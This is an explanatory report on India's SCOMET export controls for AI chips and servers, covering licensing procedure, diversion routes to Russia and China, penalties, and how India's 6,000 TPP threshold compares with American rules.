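# India's export controls on AI chips and servers, and the risk of diversion

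## Export controls, sanctions and how chips are diverted

India licenses exports of advanced AI chips, and of servers that contain them, through its SCOMET list (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies). Since October 2025, the list has included AI chips above a stated level of performance. Most of these chips are American designs that Indian companies import. The United States restricts where the chips may go next, and it has sanctions, especially on Russia, that India does not apply. The main question is therefore what happens to the chips after a company lawfully imports them into India.

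An Indian company that resells such a chip to Russia may break only American law, both American and Indian law, or, with the right permissions, neither. Governments fear diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a user or country that its original exporter had no permission to supply. Because the definition depends on the original exporter's permissions, American officials may call a sale diversion even when it is an ordinary one for the Indian trader.

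### AI chips, AI servers and dual use

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Training and running a large AI model both consist mostly of this arithmetic. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies such as the American firm Nvidia first developed for video games. An AI server is a computer that holds several AI chips, commonly eight, along with ordinary processors, memory and fast connections that let the chips share a task. Data centres link hundreds or thousands of these servers together.

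Buyers mostly want whole servers, not loose chips, so a control on chips alone would miss much of the trade. Indian law has a general rule that goods not on India's control list still need a licence if a listed component is their principal element and someone could feasibly remove it or put it to another use, according to the Directorate General of Foreign Trade (DGFT)'s *Handbook on India’s Strategic Trade Control System* (2026). The DGFT licenses most Indian exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses.

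Chips are dual-use goods. The handbook lists consumer electronics, smart homes and industrial automation as civilian uses of integrated circuits, and guided munitions, encryption and military electronics as military ones. That list covers chips in general, many of them cheap parts that end up inside a weapon. AI chips raise a different concern, because an army can use an AI server that never leaves the data centre. *India's Quest for Advanced Technology in the Era of Export Controls* (Bhandari, 2023), written for the think tank Carnegie India, quotes the reasons the US Commerce Department gave in October 2022, when it first restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The department said that China used the technology to produce advanced weapons, make military planning and logistics faster and more accurate, build autonomous military systems, and commit human rights abuses.

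A hospital reading scans and a weapons laboratory running simulations can use identical servers. Officials can measure a chip's power, but they cannot tell from the hardware whether its use will be harmless. They have to judge the buyer, largely from documents that the buyer and seller supply.

### Export controls and sanctions

Export controls apply to goods that the government has listed. Anyone who wants to send these goods abroad must satisfy the government about who will receive them and what they will be used for. Sanctions restrict dealings with a particular country, company or person, sometimes including trade in goods that are not considered sensitive.

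Suppose a reseller in Pune has imported an eight-chip server of American origin and wants to sell it to a haulage company in Moscow, which says it will use the machine to plan delivery routes. Under an export control, the official handling the application would check whether the server is on the list of controlled goods, who the haulage company is, whether route planning is a believable reason to buy so much computing power, and whether the company might pass the machine on to someone else. The official could approve the sale, ask for more documents or refuse. If the reseller were selling ordinary office laptops instead, it would probably not need a licence.

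Under a sanction, the official would need to know much less. If the government has forbidden dealings with that haulage company or its owner, supplying the laptops is as unlawful as supplying the server, and the delivery routes do not matter.

American and Indian law treat the same sale differently. American law requires a licence to send the server on to Russia, and the United States may also have sanctioned the buyer. In India, the reseller has needed a SCOMET licence since October 2025 if the server is powerful enough, and the authorities can refuse one. But India does not enforce the American and European sanctions, which are unilateral, meaning that a state or bloc imposed them without a decision of the United Nations Security Council. India does give effect to the Council's own sanctions, through an Act of 1947, but the Council, where Russia holds a veto, has imposed none on Russia.

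The United States does not separate the two instruments as neatly as the example suggests. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs most sanctions, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls on dual-use items. But BIS also keeps an Entity List of named companies that face special licence requirements, and it has written rules specifically for Russia. These are export controls in form, but to the companies they target they feel much like sanctions. A licence requirement is also not always a ban. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell certain chips to China.

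### How far each country's law reaches

American export law continues to apply to goods after they reach another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the US export regulations, covers all goods of US origin "wherever located". A re-export, meaning the shipment of such goods from one foreign country to another, can need an American licence even if no American takes part. So can a change of user within a single country, as when one company in Bengaluru sells its server to another. American law also treats a server shipped from the United States to Moscow through Mumbai as an export to Russia.

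US origin is one of several grounds for applying the rules to a product. A product made outside the United States is also covered if it contains enough controlled American parts, generally 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few countries under the tightest restrictions. There is no minimum for some high-performance computers containing controlled American chips, and for some destinations.

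The most far-reaching hook concerns technology, and it matters because an American company may design a chip that a factory in Taiwan then makes. Under what BIS calls the foreign direct product rules, a foreign-made item can come under American jurisdiction because of how somebody produced it. The version for Russia has three conditions:

- The item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is.
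- The item appears on the American control list or on certain supplementary lists for Russia.
- There is "knowledge" that the item is going to Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea, or into certain goods made in or bound for those places.

Since chip factories nearly everywhere depend on American design software and equipment, advanced chips rarely fall outside American export regulations. Whether a covered sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use, and sometimes on who owns the buyer. In guidance issued in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that advanced chips need a licence when they are for a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Selling them to a Chinese company's Mumbai subsidiary therefore requires a licence, even if the chips stay in India.

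The DGFT's handbook applies the controls to the whole of India and its exclusive economic zone, to foreigners while they are in India, and to Indian citizens and companies, including when they act abroad. Indian customs officers and courts enforce Indian statutes, so a breach of American regulations does not by itself give a customs officer grounds to hold a shipment.

Under US export rules, complying with US law does not excuse anyone from foreign law, nor does complying with foreign law excuse them from US rules, so a server in Pune is subject to both US and Indian rules. BIS may carry out checks abroad before granting a licence and after the goods ship, but its officials undertake to act consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible. Washington can, however, penalise a company unilaterally by cutting it off from American goods or sanctioning it. Bhandari's Council on Foreign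 Relations memo, *Export Controls*, highlights secondary sanctions, which the United States imposes on third parties for dealing with the targets of its primary sanctions. It also reports that the Indian government regards the Indian firms Washington has sanctioned as having broken no domestic or multilateral law.

### The multilateral regimes

"Multilateral" there refers to export control regimes, international groups in which supplier countries agree on common lists of sensitive goods and on guidelines for licensing them. India belongs to three of the four main regimes.

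India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (2016) on 27 June 2016, when the regime's chair announced it as the 35th member. The regime covers missiles, other delivery systems and the dual-use items that go into them. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2017) admitted India as its 42nd participating state on 8 December 2017. It covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods, and it matters most for chips because its lists include electronics and computers. The Australia Group (2018), which deals with materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, admitted India as its 43rd member on 19 January 2018.

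The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the one regime India has not joined, though it was the first it sought to enter. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, India sought entry after agreeing a civil nuclear deal with the United States in 2005, and only later widened the plan to all four regimes. On the day the missile regime admitted India, World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) reported that the nuclear group had met in Seoul without deciding on India's application. India has not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as all the group's members have. The application was still pending when Hibbs (2024) reviewed it in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*. In June 2026 India was still collecting statements of support, the latest from Slovakia, as India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach* reported.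 India's absence matters little for chips, because the group governs nuclear trade and India has aligned its SCOMET list with the group's control lists anyway.

India's membership in an export control regime does not directly bind exporters. The Australia Group calls itself "cooperative and voluntary", and when India joined, it cited its own law-based export control system as the means of carrying out the group's guidelines. The other regimes work the same way. If Wassenaar members agree to add a type of processor to their list, the change binds a company in India only once the government has written it into law, normally by amending the SCOMET list.

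A government can also control more than the regimes require. The United States did so with advanced chips in October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Bhandari sees the real divergence between India and the United States here. The regimes restrict types of goods and name no country as a target, which suits India's wish for an independent foreign policy. The newer American arrangements target particular countries. One is a coalition of thirty-nine states, not including India, that denies certain goods to Russia. Goods can therefore be lawfully exported from India to Russia while India remains a member of Wassenaar in good standing.

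### Three forms of diversion

The simplest form is physical re-export. Goods arrive in India, clear customs, and leave again for a country that the original supplier could not have served, as happened with the Nvidia servers that went from Mumbai to Russia in 2024. Bhandari warned in 2023 against India becoming such a conduit, and wrote that Indian customs usually could not see the final destination or nature of the goods. People he spoke to for the later memo disagreed. They thought customs could monitor such shipments, and that the problem was that Indian firms did not know the American rules. The two explanations call for different remedies, and neither comes with much evidence.

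Indian exports of computer-controlled machine tools to Russia may be an example of re-export. They rose by 50,088 percent between the financial years 2022–23 and 2023–24, though the percentage is so large mainly because the trade started from almost nothing. Bhandari thinks it possible that the tools were made in other countries and passed through India on the way to Russia.

In the second form, an intermediary arranges the trade. A company in one country finds the goods, signs the contracts and collects the payment, while the goods may travel between two other countries. Investigators can easily confuse the country that shipped the goods with the country that sold them. Bhandari cites a January 2024 study by the KSE Institute in Kyiv on how Russia obtains components for military production. The study found that India was among the main countries shipping prohibited goods to Russia but was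 not a main seller of them. If that is right, sellers based elsewhere were behind much of the trade through Indian ports, and penalties on Indian traders would affect only part of it. The study predates India's chip control and concerns military components generally, so it is not conclusive evidence of how AI servers move.

The third form, remote use, hardly fits the definition of diversion, because no item moves. A customer abroad rents time on chips in a data centre, sends code and data over the internet, and receives the results, which may include a fully trained AI model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, regards this as a key route by which Chinese AI laboratories obtain advanced computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026).

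American law did not cover the practice until 19 November 2026, when the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) took effect. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country. Citing the risk of physical diversion, the rule also extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but not to India. Customers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from these added requirements.

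Indian controls cover physical goods, software, and technology sent electronically. But the handbook defines technology as information that a person can use to develop, produce or use goods, or to provide a service connected with a listed item. A customer who rents time on a chip in Mumbai receives the output of a calculation, and the definition was probably not written with such a customer in mind.

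## How India licenses the export of a listed item

An imported server, such as the Pune reseller's American one, needs the same permission to leave India as one built there. *Foreign Trade Policy 2023* (2023), the government's main statement of its trade rules, requires an authorisation to export imported goods that are on the SCOMET list, even from a customs-bonded warehouse, unless a specific exemption applies.

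### The statutes and the list

The main statute is the Foreign Trade (Development and Regulation) Act 1992, which lets the central government restrict exports. In 2010 Parliament added Chapter IVA, on specified goods, services and technology, which is now the legal basis for the SCOMET controls. The chapter incorporates parts of the 2005 WMD Act, which deals with weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems. India passed that Act after UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to keep such weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. The WMD Act covers transfers, goods in transit and brokering as well as exports.

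In 2022 Parliament amended the WMD Act to ban the financing of any activity the Act prohibits and to let the government freeze, seize or attach the assets of those involved. The amendment would apply to a sale of AI servers only if the sale were linked to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them. The Customs Act 1962 allows customs officers to seize goods that someone tries to export unlawfully.

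These Acts leave most of the detail to documents that the government can change without going back to Parliament. Chapter 10 of the Foreign Trade Policy contains the SCOMET policy, and Chapter 10 of the Directorate General of Foreign Trade (DGFT)'s *Handbook of Procedures, 2023* (2023) contains the licensing procedure. The list is an appendix to India's official classification of exports and imports. The 2023 documents are still current. In its August notification to the WTO (2026), India cited the 1992 Act and the 2023 Policy as the basis for its restrictions on defence goods. The DGFT also revised the procedures in June through its *Amendments in Para 2.88 of Handbook of Procedures* (2026).

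India's first control list dates from 1995, and the SCOMET list replaced it in 2001. It has nine categories, numbered 0 to 8. The Department of Atomic Energy licenses the nuclear items in Category 0, the Department of Defence Production licenses nearly all the munitions in Category 6, and the DGFT licenses almost everything else. Electronics and computers are in Category 8. Category 7 was empty until September 2025, when the government filled it with "Certain Emerging Technologies and related items".

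### From classification to shipment

The Pune reseller must first find out whether the server is on the list, and under which entry. If two headings fit, the more specific one applies, and the end use also counts. Second-hand goods need a licence, as new ones do.

Customs officers may disagree with the reseller's answer when the server reaches the port. *SCOMET items*, a guide by the consultancy Afleo, describes a June 2025 customs instruction meant to reduce the resulting delays. The customs board keeps a repository of official clarifications about which goods are on the list, and exporters should check it before shipping. If the answer isn't there, the question can go to a single office at the board, with the full technical documents and the local commissioner's approval.

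If the server is on the list, the reseller applies online. For a first export of an item, the DGFT asks for the purchase order, the technical specification, a diagram of the supply chain and an end-user certificate, which is a signed statement of who will use the item and for what. Every company in the chain has to complete a certificate on its own letterhead. If a trader in Dubai buys the server and a warehouse in Moscow receives it for the haulage company, each of the three companies has to complete one. The DGFT asks for the paper originals as well as scanned copies.

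The certificate contains three promises to the Indian government:

- The user will keep to the stated purpose, and will not modify or copy the item without the government's consent.
- Nobody will transfer the item, or any copy or derivative of it, without that consent.
- The user will help with any checks the government wants to make.

Once the server has left India, the government relies mostly on these promises. A buyer who plans to pass the server on will sign them anyway, and an Indian court would have trouble enforcing them against a company in Moscow. The government can also ask the buyer's own state for assurances about use and onward transfer, though their value may vary by state. So a great deal depends on what officials find out before they grant the licence.

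They check the buyer's credentials, whether the stated use is believable, and whether the item fits the buyer's line of business. A haulage company might pass these checks if it ordered one server for route planning, but should not if it ordered two hundred. Indian embassies help with the checks, and an application can be rejected if the buyer or end user has not answered the Indian mission's questions, according to the Directorate General of Foreign Trade's 2026 handbook. Many of the other problems the handbook describes are clerical, such as a missing certificate from an intermediary, a certificate that gives no specific end use, or a purchase order whose quantities do not match the application.

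The handbook's list of documents for a first export does not include the foreign licence under which the goods came to India. Officials can ask for more than the list contains, but a reseller could apparently file a complete application without telling them that the United States restricts where the server may go.

### How the committee decides

The DGFT sends most applications to the Inter-Ministerial Working Group (IMWG), a committee of ministries and agencies that meets under the DGFT's roof. Its criteria are broad:

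- the credentials of the end user, the credibility of the declared use, and the integrity of the chain from supplier to end user
- whether the item, including the timing of its export, could contribute to uses that conflict with India's security, foreign policy, non-proliferation goals or treaty obligations
- the risk that terrorists or other non-state actors will get the item
- the recipient country's own export controls, and its weapons programmes
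- any bilateral or multilateral arrangement that India belongs to or follows, including the control lists of the four export control regimes

The criteria do not include American or European sanctions, or the re-export conditions of the country that supplied the goods. The committee can still take these into account under "foreign policy goals", a phrase broad enough to leave the choice to the government of the day. If New Delhi decided that a sale to Moscow would damage its relations with Washington, the committee could refuse the licence on that ground. New Delhi could equally decide that trade with Russia serves India's foreign policy.

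Members "will endeavour" to send their comments within 30 days of receiving an application. If they do not comment, the application goes to a meeting of the committee, normally held once a month, rather than being approved by default. An agenda from the Directorate General of Foreign Trade (2021) lists the meeting of 22 September as the sixth in a financial year that began in April, so the committee seems to have been keeping to that schedule.

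When the committee defers a case and every agency later agrees, the chair can issue the licence without waiting for the next meeting. Since August 2024, a more junior official nominated by the chair or the Director General of Foreign Trade can also do this. Cases the committee cannot agree on go to the Director General.

A licence lasts 24 months. The DGFT can extend it by six months at a time, up to a year in total, except for transfers of software and technology. After shipping the server, the exporter keeps the records for at least five years.

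### Repeat orders and stockists

A company that wants to export the same item again to the same buyer, intermediaries and end user, for the same use, can file a repeat order within three years of the original licence. The committee's chair approves it without consulting the members, and the DGFT aims to issue the licence within a week. The committee confirms the approval afterwards and can refuse further repeats. The DGFT can recall the licence if it receives an adverse report about any of the shipments.

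The official texts differ on what review is needed when an exporter wants to send a previously approved item to a new buyer. Under the Handbook of Procedures, the chair can approve the same item for a different country or company after checking only the foreign parties' credentials. The 2026 handbook tells exporters to file a fresh application, which the full committee will assess. But the 2026 handbook is a guide that disclaims legal force, so the shorter check may still be available. The difference matters for diversion because a second ministry might have information about the new buyer.

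Repeat orders must be in proportion to the end user's "annual operational capacity", to stop a trusted buyer from ordering more than it needs. The buyer certifies how much of the item its plant would use in a year at full output. The handbook's example is 100 kilograms of sodium sulphide. This limit works for a chemical plant, whose machinery restricts how much it can consume, but less well for a data centre, which can nearly always use more servers or claim that it can.

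The stock-and-sale route is for exporters who do not yet know their final customers. An Indian company sends goods in bulk to a "stockist" abroad, which sells them on. The committee approves the export to the stockist and can approve, in principle, a list of countries where the final users may be. The stockist then needs no further Indian permission to sell within its own country or to users in the approved countries, though its own country's export controls still apply. The Indian exporter has to go back to the committee before the stockist can sell to a user anywhere else.

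Until 2025 the stockist normally had to be the exporter's parent or subsidiary. The Directorate General of Foreign Trade's *Amendments to Para 10.10 of the Handbook of Procedures (HBP) 2023* (2025) opened the route to affiliates, equipment manufacturers and contract manufacturers. It excludes nuclear items, munitions and transfers of technology, but not computers.

The exporter has three months after each sale to send the DGFT the final user's certificate, and must report the remaining stock every January. So for sales to approved countries, the DGFT may learn who has a server up to three months after the user received it. If the user turns out to be unsuitable, officials can penalise the exporter or cancel the authorisation, but they cannot easily get the server back.

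Simplified procedures also apply to goods that leave India temporarily or go back to their supplier. A company can take a listed item to a trade fair without an end-user certificate, provided it does not sell or rent anything and brings the item back within 90 days of the event. It can also return an imported item to the supplier or send it abroad for repair. However, the DGFT will not let an imported item go abroad for repair if the country that first licensed its export has suspended, modified or revoked that licence.

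### General authorisations

India has six general authorisations, each a single permission that covers many exports of a class of items to approved countries. Exporters can ship any quantity but must report the exports afterwards.

| General authorisation | Items | Valid for | Compliance programme and customs certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-company transfers (GAICT) | Category 8, including software and technology, apart from an excluded list | 3 years | Compliance programme, which can be the foreign parent's |
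| Telecommunications (GAET) | Telecommunications hardware, apart from an excluded list | 3 years | Both |
| Information security (GAEIS) | Information security goods and software, but not technology | 3 years | Both |
| Export after repair (GAER) | Imported items repaired in India | 1 year | Programme within a corporate group; both for outside vendors and manufacturers |
| Chemicals (GAEC) | Certain chemicals and related equipment | 5 years | Certificate optional |
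| Drones (GAED) | Drones with a range up to 25 km and a payload up to 25 kg | 3 years | Compliance programme |

The compliance programme is a company's written system for obeying export control law. It sets out who classifies products, who can release a stopped shipment, how staff screen customers, and what happens after a mistake. The DGFT's model checklist includes a question about UN sanctions but none about the re-export rules of supplier countries. Indian customs issues the customs certificate under its Authorised Economic Operator programme, through which it has approved nearly 5,000 businesses as meeting its standards for supply-chain security. The telecommunications and information security authorisations require certification at the programme's second tier.

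Holders of most of these authorisations report to the DGFT every quarter, by the end of the month after the quarter ends. Under the telecommunications authorisation, for instance, the company sends certificates for its first supply chain when it applies, and those for later customers with its quarterly reports. A customer who takes delivery in early January may therefore not appear in a report until the end of April.

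None of the six is specifically for computers or AI chips. The closest is the one for transfers within a company, because it covers Category 8. It has 41 approved countries, the same as the number of Wassenaar Arrangement members besides India. The list includes Russia but not China or the United Arab Emirates, though the committee can add countries case by case.

An Indian company with a subsidiary in Moscow could in principle use this authorisation to send it a Category 8 computer, if the computer is not on the excluded list and the two companies have a contract for services such as design or testing. The Pune reseller could not use it to supply the haulage company, because the end user must belong to the exporter's corporate group. The authorisation does not cover anything in Category 7. Once the goods reach the foreign subsidiary or parent, the law of that company's country governs any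 further re-export.

The telecommunications and information security authorisations, which the DGFT introduced in March 2024, are where Indian procedure pays most attention to the law of the supplier country. A company that wants to re-export imported items under either has to supply:

- the Indian customs entry showing that it imported those items
- the export licence from the country they came from, if there was one
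- evidence that the supplier country does not restrict their re-export from India

The 2026 handbook lists the licence and the evidence as separate requirements, but the Handbook of Procedures joins them with "or", so the licence alone might be enough. Under the procedures, if a restriction does exist, the exporter writes a letter explaining which countries or companies it affects. The text does not require the DGFT to refuse the authorisation or to exclude those countries from it, though an official with the letter on file would find it hard to claim later not to have known.

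The company must also accept that the DGFT will act against it under the 1992 Act for any false declaration. An exporter who hides an American restriction in one of these applications therefore breaks Indian law, even though ignoring the restriction may not itself be illegal in India. Ordinary first exports of computers have no equivalent rule, which is odd because a powerful AI server is the more sensitive item. For transfers within a company, proof of the foreign parent's licence exception is optional, but the Indian authorisation expires when that exception does.

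### When an unlisted item needs a licence

A catch-all control lets a state require a licence for an item that is not on its list because of how the item might be used. India's is in paragraph 10.05 of both the Foreign Trade Policy and the Handbook of Procedures. An exporter must apply for a licence if it knows or has reason to believe, or the DGFT has told it in writing, that an item has "a potential risk of use in or diversion to" weapons of mass destruction, missile systems or military use. The DGFT can then grant or refuse the licence as if the item were on the list.

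"Potential risk" is a low standard, but unless the DGFT has written to the exporter, the control applies only if the exporter at least has reason to believe that the risk exists. An exporter who asks few questions will have little reason to believe it does. The DGFT can partly make up for this by writing to the exporter, but only if Indian officials hear about a planned sale before the goods leave, and exporters of unlisted goods don't have to tell the DGFT about their sales.

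The Handbook of Procedures defines military use as "incorporation into items listed under SCOMET Category 6", or the use, development or production of the military items in that category. The control therefore depends on how the buyer uses the item, and a sale to an army does not automatically trigger it. It applies if a missile designer runs flight simulations on a server, because the server is being used to develop a Category 6 item, but not if the army's pay office uses the same server for salaries.

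Many military uses of AI fall in between. Software that plans supply convoys, for example, makes an army more effective, and the US Commerce Department cited logistics among the uses that led to its 2022 chip controls. But it is debatable whether planning a convoy counts as "use" of the listed vehicles in it, and an exporter who wanted to make the sale would presumably argue that it does not.

The paragraph names no countries, so military use can trigger the control whether the buyer is in Russia or France. It also covers items of any power, so a server too weak to be on the list still needs a licence if the exporter has reason to think it will help to build a listed weapon. A company that holds a general authorisation for transfers within a group, telecommunications or information security must stop using it for any item it suspects is for military use, and apply for an ordinary licence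 instead.

The legal basis for the military part is somewhat doubtful. Paragraph 10.05 of *Foreign Trade Policy 2023* cites the WMD Act as authority for controlling unlisted items, but that Act is about weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems. Control of a sale connected only with artillery, for example, would seem to depend on the government's general power over exports in the 1992 Act. An exporter who was prosecuted, rather than refused a licence, might well use this doubt in its defence.

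### Penalties and voluntary disclosure

Under the 1992 Act, the DGFT can fine an exporter up to five times the value of the goods. If the Pune reseller sold its server for $300,000 without a licence, the fine could reach $1.5 million. The DGFT can also suspend or cancel the company's importer-exporter code, the registration it needs to import or export. A reseller of imported servers would probably go out of business without it. Serious cases can lead to prison under the WMD Act, the Customs Act or the 1992 Act.

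Companies that report their own violations may receive lighter penalties. Under the 2026 handbook, a company emails the DGFT as soon as it has confirmed a violation internally. It then reviews its other trade for similar breaches and files a disclosure form with the licences, end-user certificates and shipping papers. The export compliance manager or someone more senior signs the covering letter. If customs or another source confirms the violation, the DGFT issues a notice asking the company to show cause why it should not be penalised, and the company normally has 30 days to disclose everything.

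The committee that considers licences also considers companies' disclosures of breaches. It asks, among other things, whether it would normally have approved the export, whether the breach was deliberate or systematic, whether senior managers knew, and whether the company has broken the rules before. It can recommend that the DGFT take no further action, issue a notice, or proceed to a formal order with penalties. Disclosure is only a mitigating factor, and the handbook warns that a company may still face penalties or prosecution.

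A company that comes forward only after customs or the DGFT has contacted it does not qualify. The procedure also excludes nuclear items and chemicals covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention, but not computing goods.

The types of violation that a company can disclose include exporting a listed item without a licence, dealing unknowingly with someone under UN sanctions, and failing to keep records or file reports, but not breaking the supplier country's re-export rules. A reseller that found it had exported a server with a valid Indian licence but without the required American one would therefore have nothing to disclose to the Indian government, though it might have a violation to disclose to the US government.

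### Licences, refusals and prosecutions

India publishes little about how often it uses these powers, but the total value of the licences has grown sharply. In the financial year 2011–12, India granted 158 licences for listed items worth $47.57 million, according to EximGuru's *DGFT bars export of strategic items to rogue entities* (2012), a reposted newspaper report. Outlook Business' *India's Regulatory System Ensures Transparent Process for High-Tech Exports* gives official figures of $1.4 billion for 2023 and $2.8 billion for 2024.

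The later total is about 59 times the earlier one, but the comparison is rough. The government has added to the list since 2012, and a licence records what a company may export, which can be more than it ships. All these figures predate the chip control of October 2025, so they exclude any AI servers the DGFT has licensed under it.

Figures for refusals are older still. Unnamed sources told the newspaper in 2012 that the DGFT and the Department of Atomic Energy had turned down 13 applications the year before. If that covers the same period as the 158 licences, India refused about one application in thirteen. Many of the rejected exports were for buyers in the Middle East and Africa, and were refused after intelligence agencies found that the buyers or end users had earlier links to proliferation networks. The sources also said that suspected proliferators used importers with clean records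 in other countries to get around the controls. End-user certificates have the same weakness today, because they name only the declared buyer, who may be acting for someone else.

None of these figures separates computing goods from the rest. The 2026 handbook describes the penalties in detail but contains no count of refusals, fines or prosecutions and no example of a case involving computers. A researcher may be able to assemble a fuller picture from the minutes of the committee's meetings, which the DGFT was posting on its website in 2021. Without such a count, an exporter who knows the maximum penalty still has no good way to estimate the chance of being penalised for selling a server without a licence.

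## India's 2025 control on AI chips and the computer rule before it

India's control on AI chips took effect on 23 October 2025. The government introduced it through the DGFT's *Notification on Revision of SCOMET List* (2025), number 31 of the 2025–26 financial year, issued on 23 September to give companies 30 days to prepare. The notification uses powers in the 1992 Act to replace the SCOMET list with a revised version. The chips appear in Category 7 of that version, though the notification itself does not mention them.

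India already controlled some AI servers before the 2025 control, under an older entry, 8A403, that covers powerful computers of every kind. That entry probably applied to a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. But it measures performance on a type of arithmetic that matters for scientific simulation and very little for AI, so it misses some of the newest AI servers.

### What Category 7 covers

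Category 7 was still empty in the two previous editions of the list, DGFT's *Appendix 3* (2023) and DGFT's *Appendix 3* (2024). The current edition, DGFT's *Appendix 3* as revised in 2025, fills it with quantum computers, extreme cooling systems, chipmaking tools, metal 3D printers, and specially purified silicon and germanium. AI chips take up two entries:

- **7A302** covers integrated circuits with a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more.
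- **7A402** covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one such chip.

An exporter therefore needs a licence for the chip on its own, for the circuit board that carries it and for the finished server. Officials no longer have to decide whether the chip is the principal element of a computer, because a single covered chip is enough to make the computer subject to control.

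Neither entry mentions AI. *Inclusion of Category 7 for emerging technologies*, by the law firm Trilegal, gives AI chips as its example of what 7A302 covers, and few other chips are fast enough to qualify. But the entry has no exception for consumer products. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, has a TPP of about 6,700, so anyone exporting a gaming PC that contains one appears to need a SCOMET licence, although the government was probably not worried about gaming PCs.

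The threshold applies to each chip separately, so 7A402 covers a server with a single chip of 6,000 but not a server with eight chips of 5,900 each, even though those eight total 47,200.

### Calculating a chip's TPP

TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the basic step in running a neural network. The formula doubles the figure because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Datasheets usually give the doubled figure already, as TOPS or teraflops, so an exporter can multiply that figure by the bit length.

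Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can perform 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which its datasheet lists as 312 teraflops. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is below the threshold, so 7A302 does not cover it. The fastest version of its successor, the H100, reaches about 989 teraflops at 16 bits. Its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than two and a half times the threshold.

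Multiplying by the bit length makes it possible to compare chips that work at different precisions. The A100 can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but the 8-bit numbers are half as long, so the result is again 4,992. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the exporter has to use the highest score. If the chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

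The DGFT text presumes that a chip's true speed is the highest the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so classifying a chip is fairly easy and requires no testing. But a brochure may give two speeds, because Nvidia's recent chips can skip some multiplications when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a regular pattern, which doubles the advertised speed. The Indian rule counts only "dense" arithmetic, which doesn't use this shortcut. This determines the A100's classification, because its advertised 624 teraflops with the shortcut would give a TPP of 9,984, twice the dense figure.

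The official text also contains a mistake that affects the A100. It gives 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 teraflops at 16 bits as examples of how a chip might reach 6,000. The first is right (750 × 8 = 6,000), but the second comes to only 4,800 (300 × 16) and should be 375 teraflops. The A100, at 312 teraflops, is therefore covered under the example but not under the formula. The formula is the definition and should prevail, but a cautious exporter of A100s might want a written answer from the DGFT first.

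### Comparison with the American thresholds

The American thresholds date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 rule. BIS calculates TPP in the same way but sets the main threshold lower, at 4,800. It also uses a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. (Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts.) The rule has two tiers:

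- The upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier covers less powerful data-centre chips. They need either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The density test is meant to stop buyers from getting the same computing power out of a larger number of small, efficient chips. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre chip, for example, performs about 242 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 1,936, well below 4,800. But its silicon measures only about 294 square millimetres, so its density is 6.6 and it falls in the upper tier. India has no density test, and the L4 is far below India's threshold.

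Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the 2023 rule. It performs 148 teraflops at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, just below the 3.2 threshold. The chip therefore falls outside both tiers, but BIS still restricted it in 2025 by telling Nvidia directly that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China.

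The table applies both rules to eight Nvidia chips, using dense arithmetic.

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Above India's threshold | Above an American threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 242 | 8 | 1,936 | No | Yes, by density |
| H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 | No | No |
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 661 | 8 | 5,288 | No | Yes |
| L40S | 733 | 8 | 5,864 | No | Yes |
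| RTX 5090 | 838 | 8 | 6,704 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 | Yes | Yes |

The B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, has two pieces of silicon in one package. Each would score about 18,000 on its own, so it makes no difference whether an official counts them together or separately.

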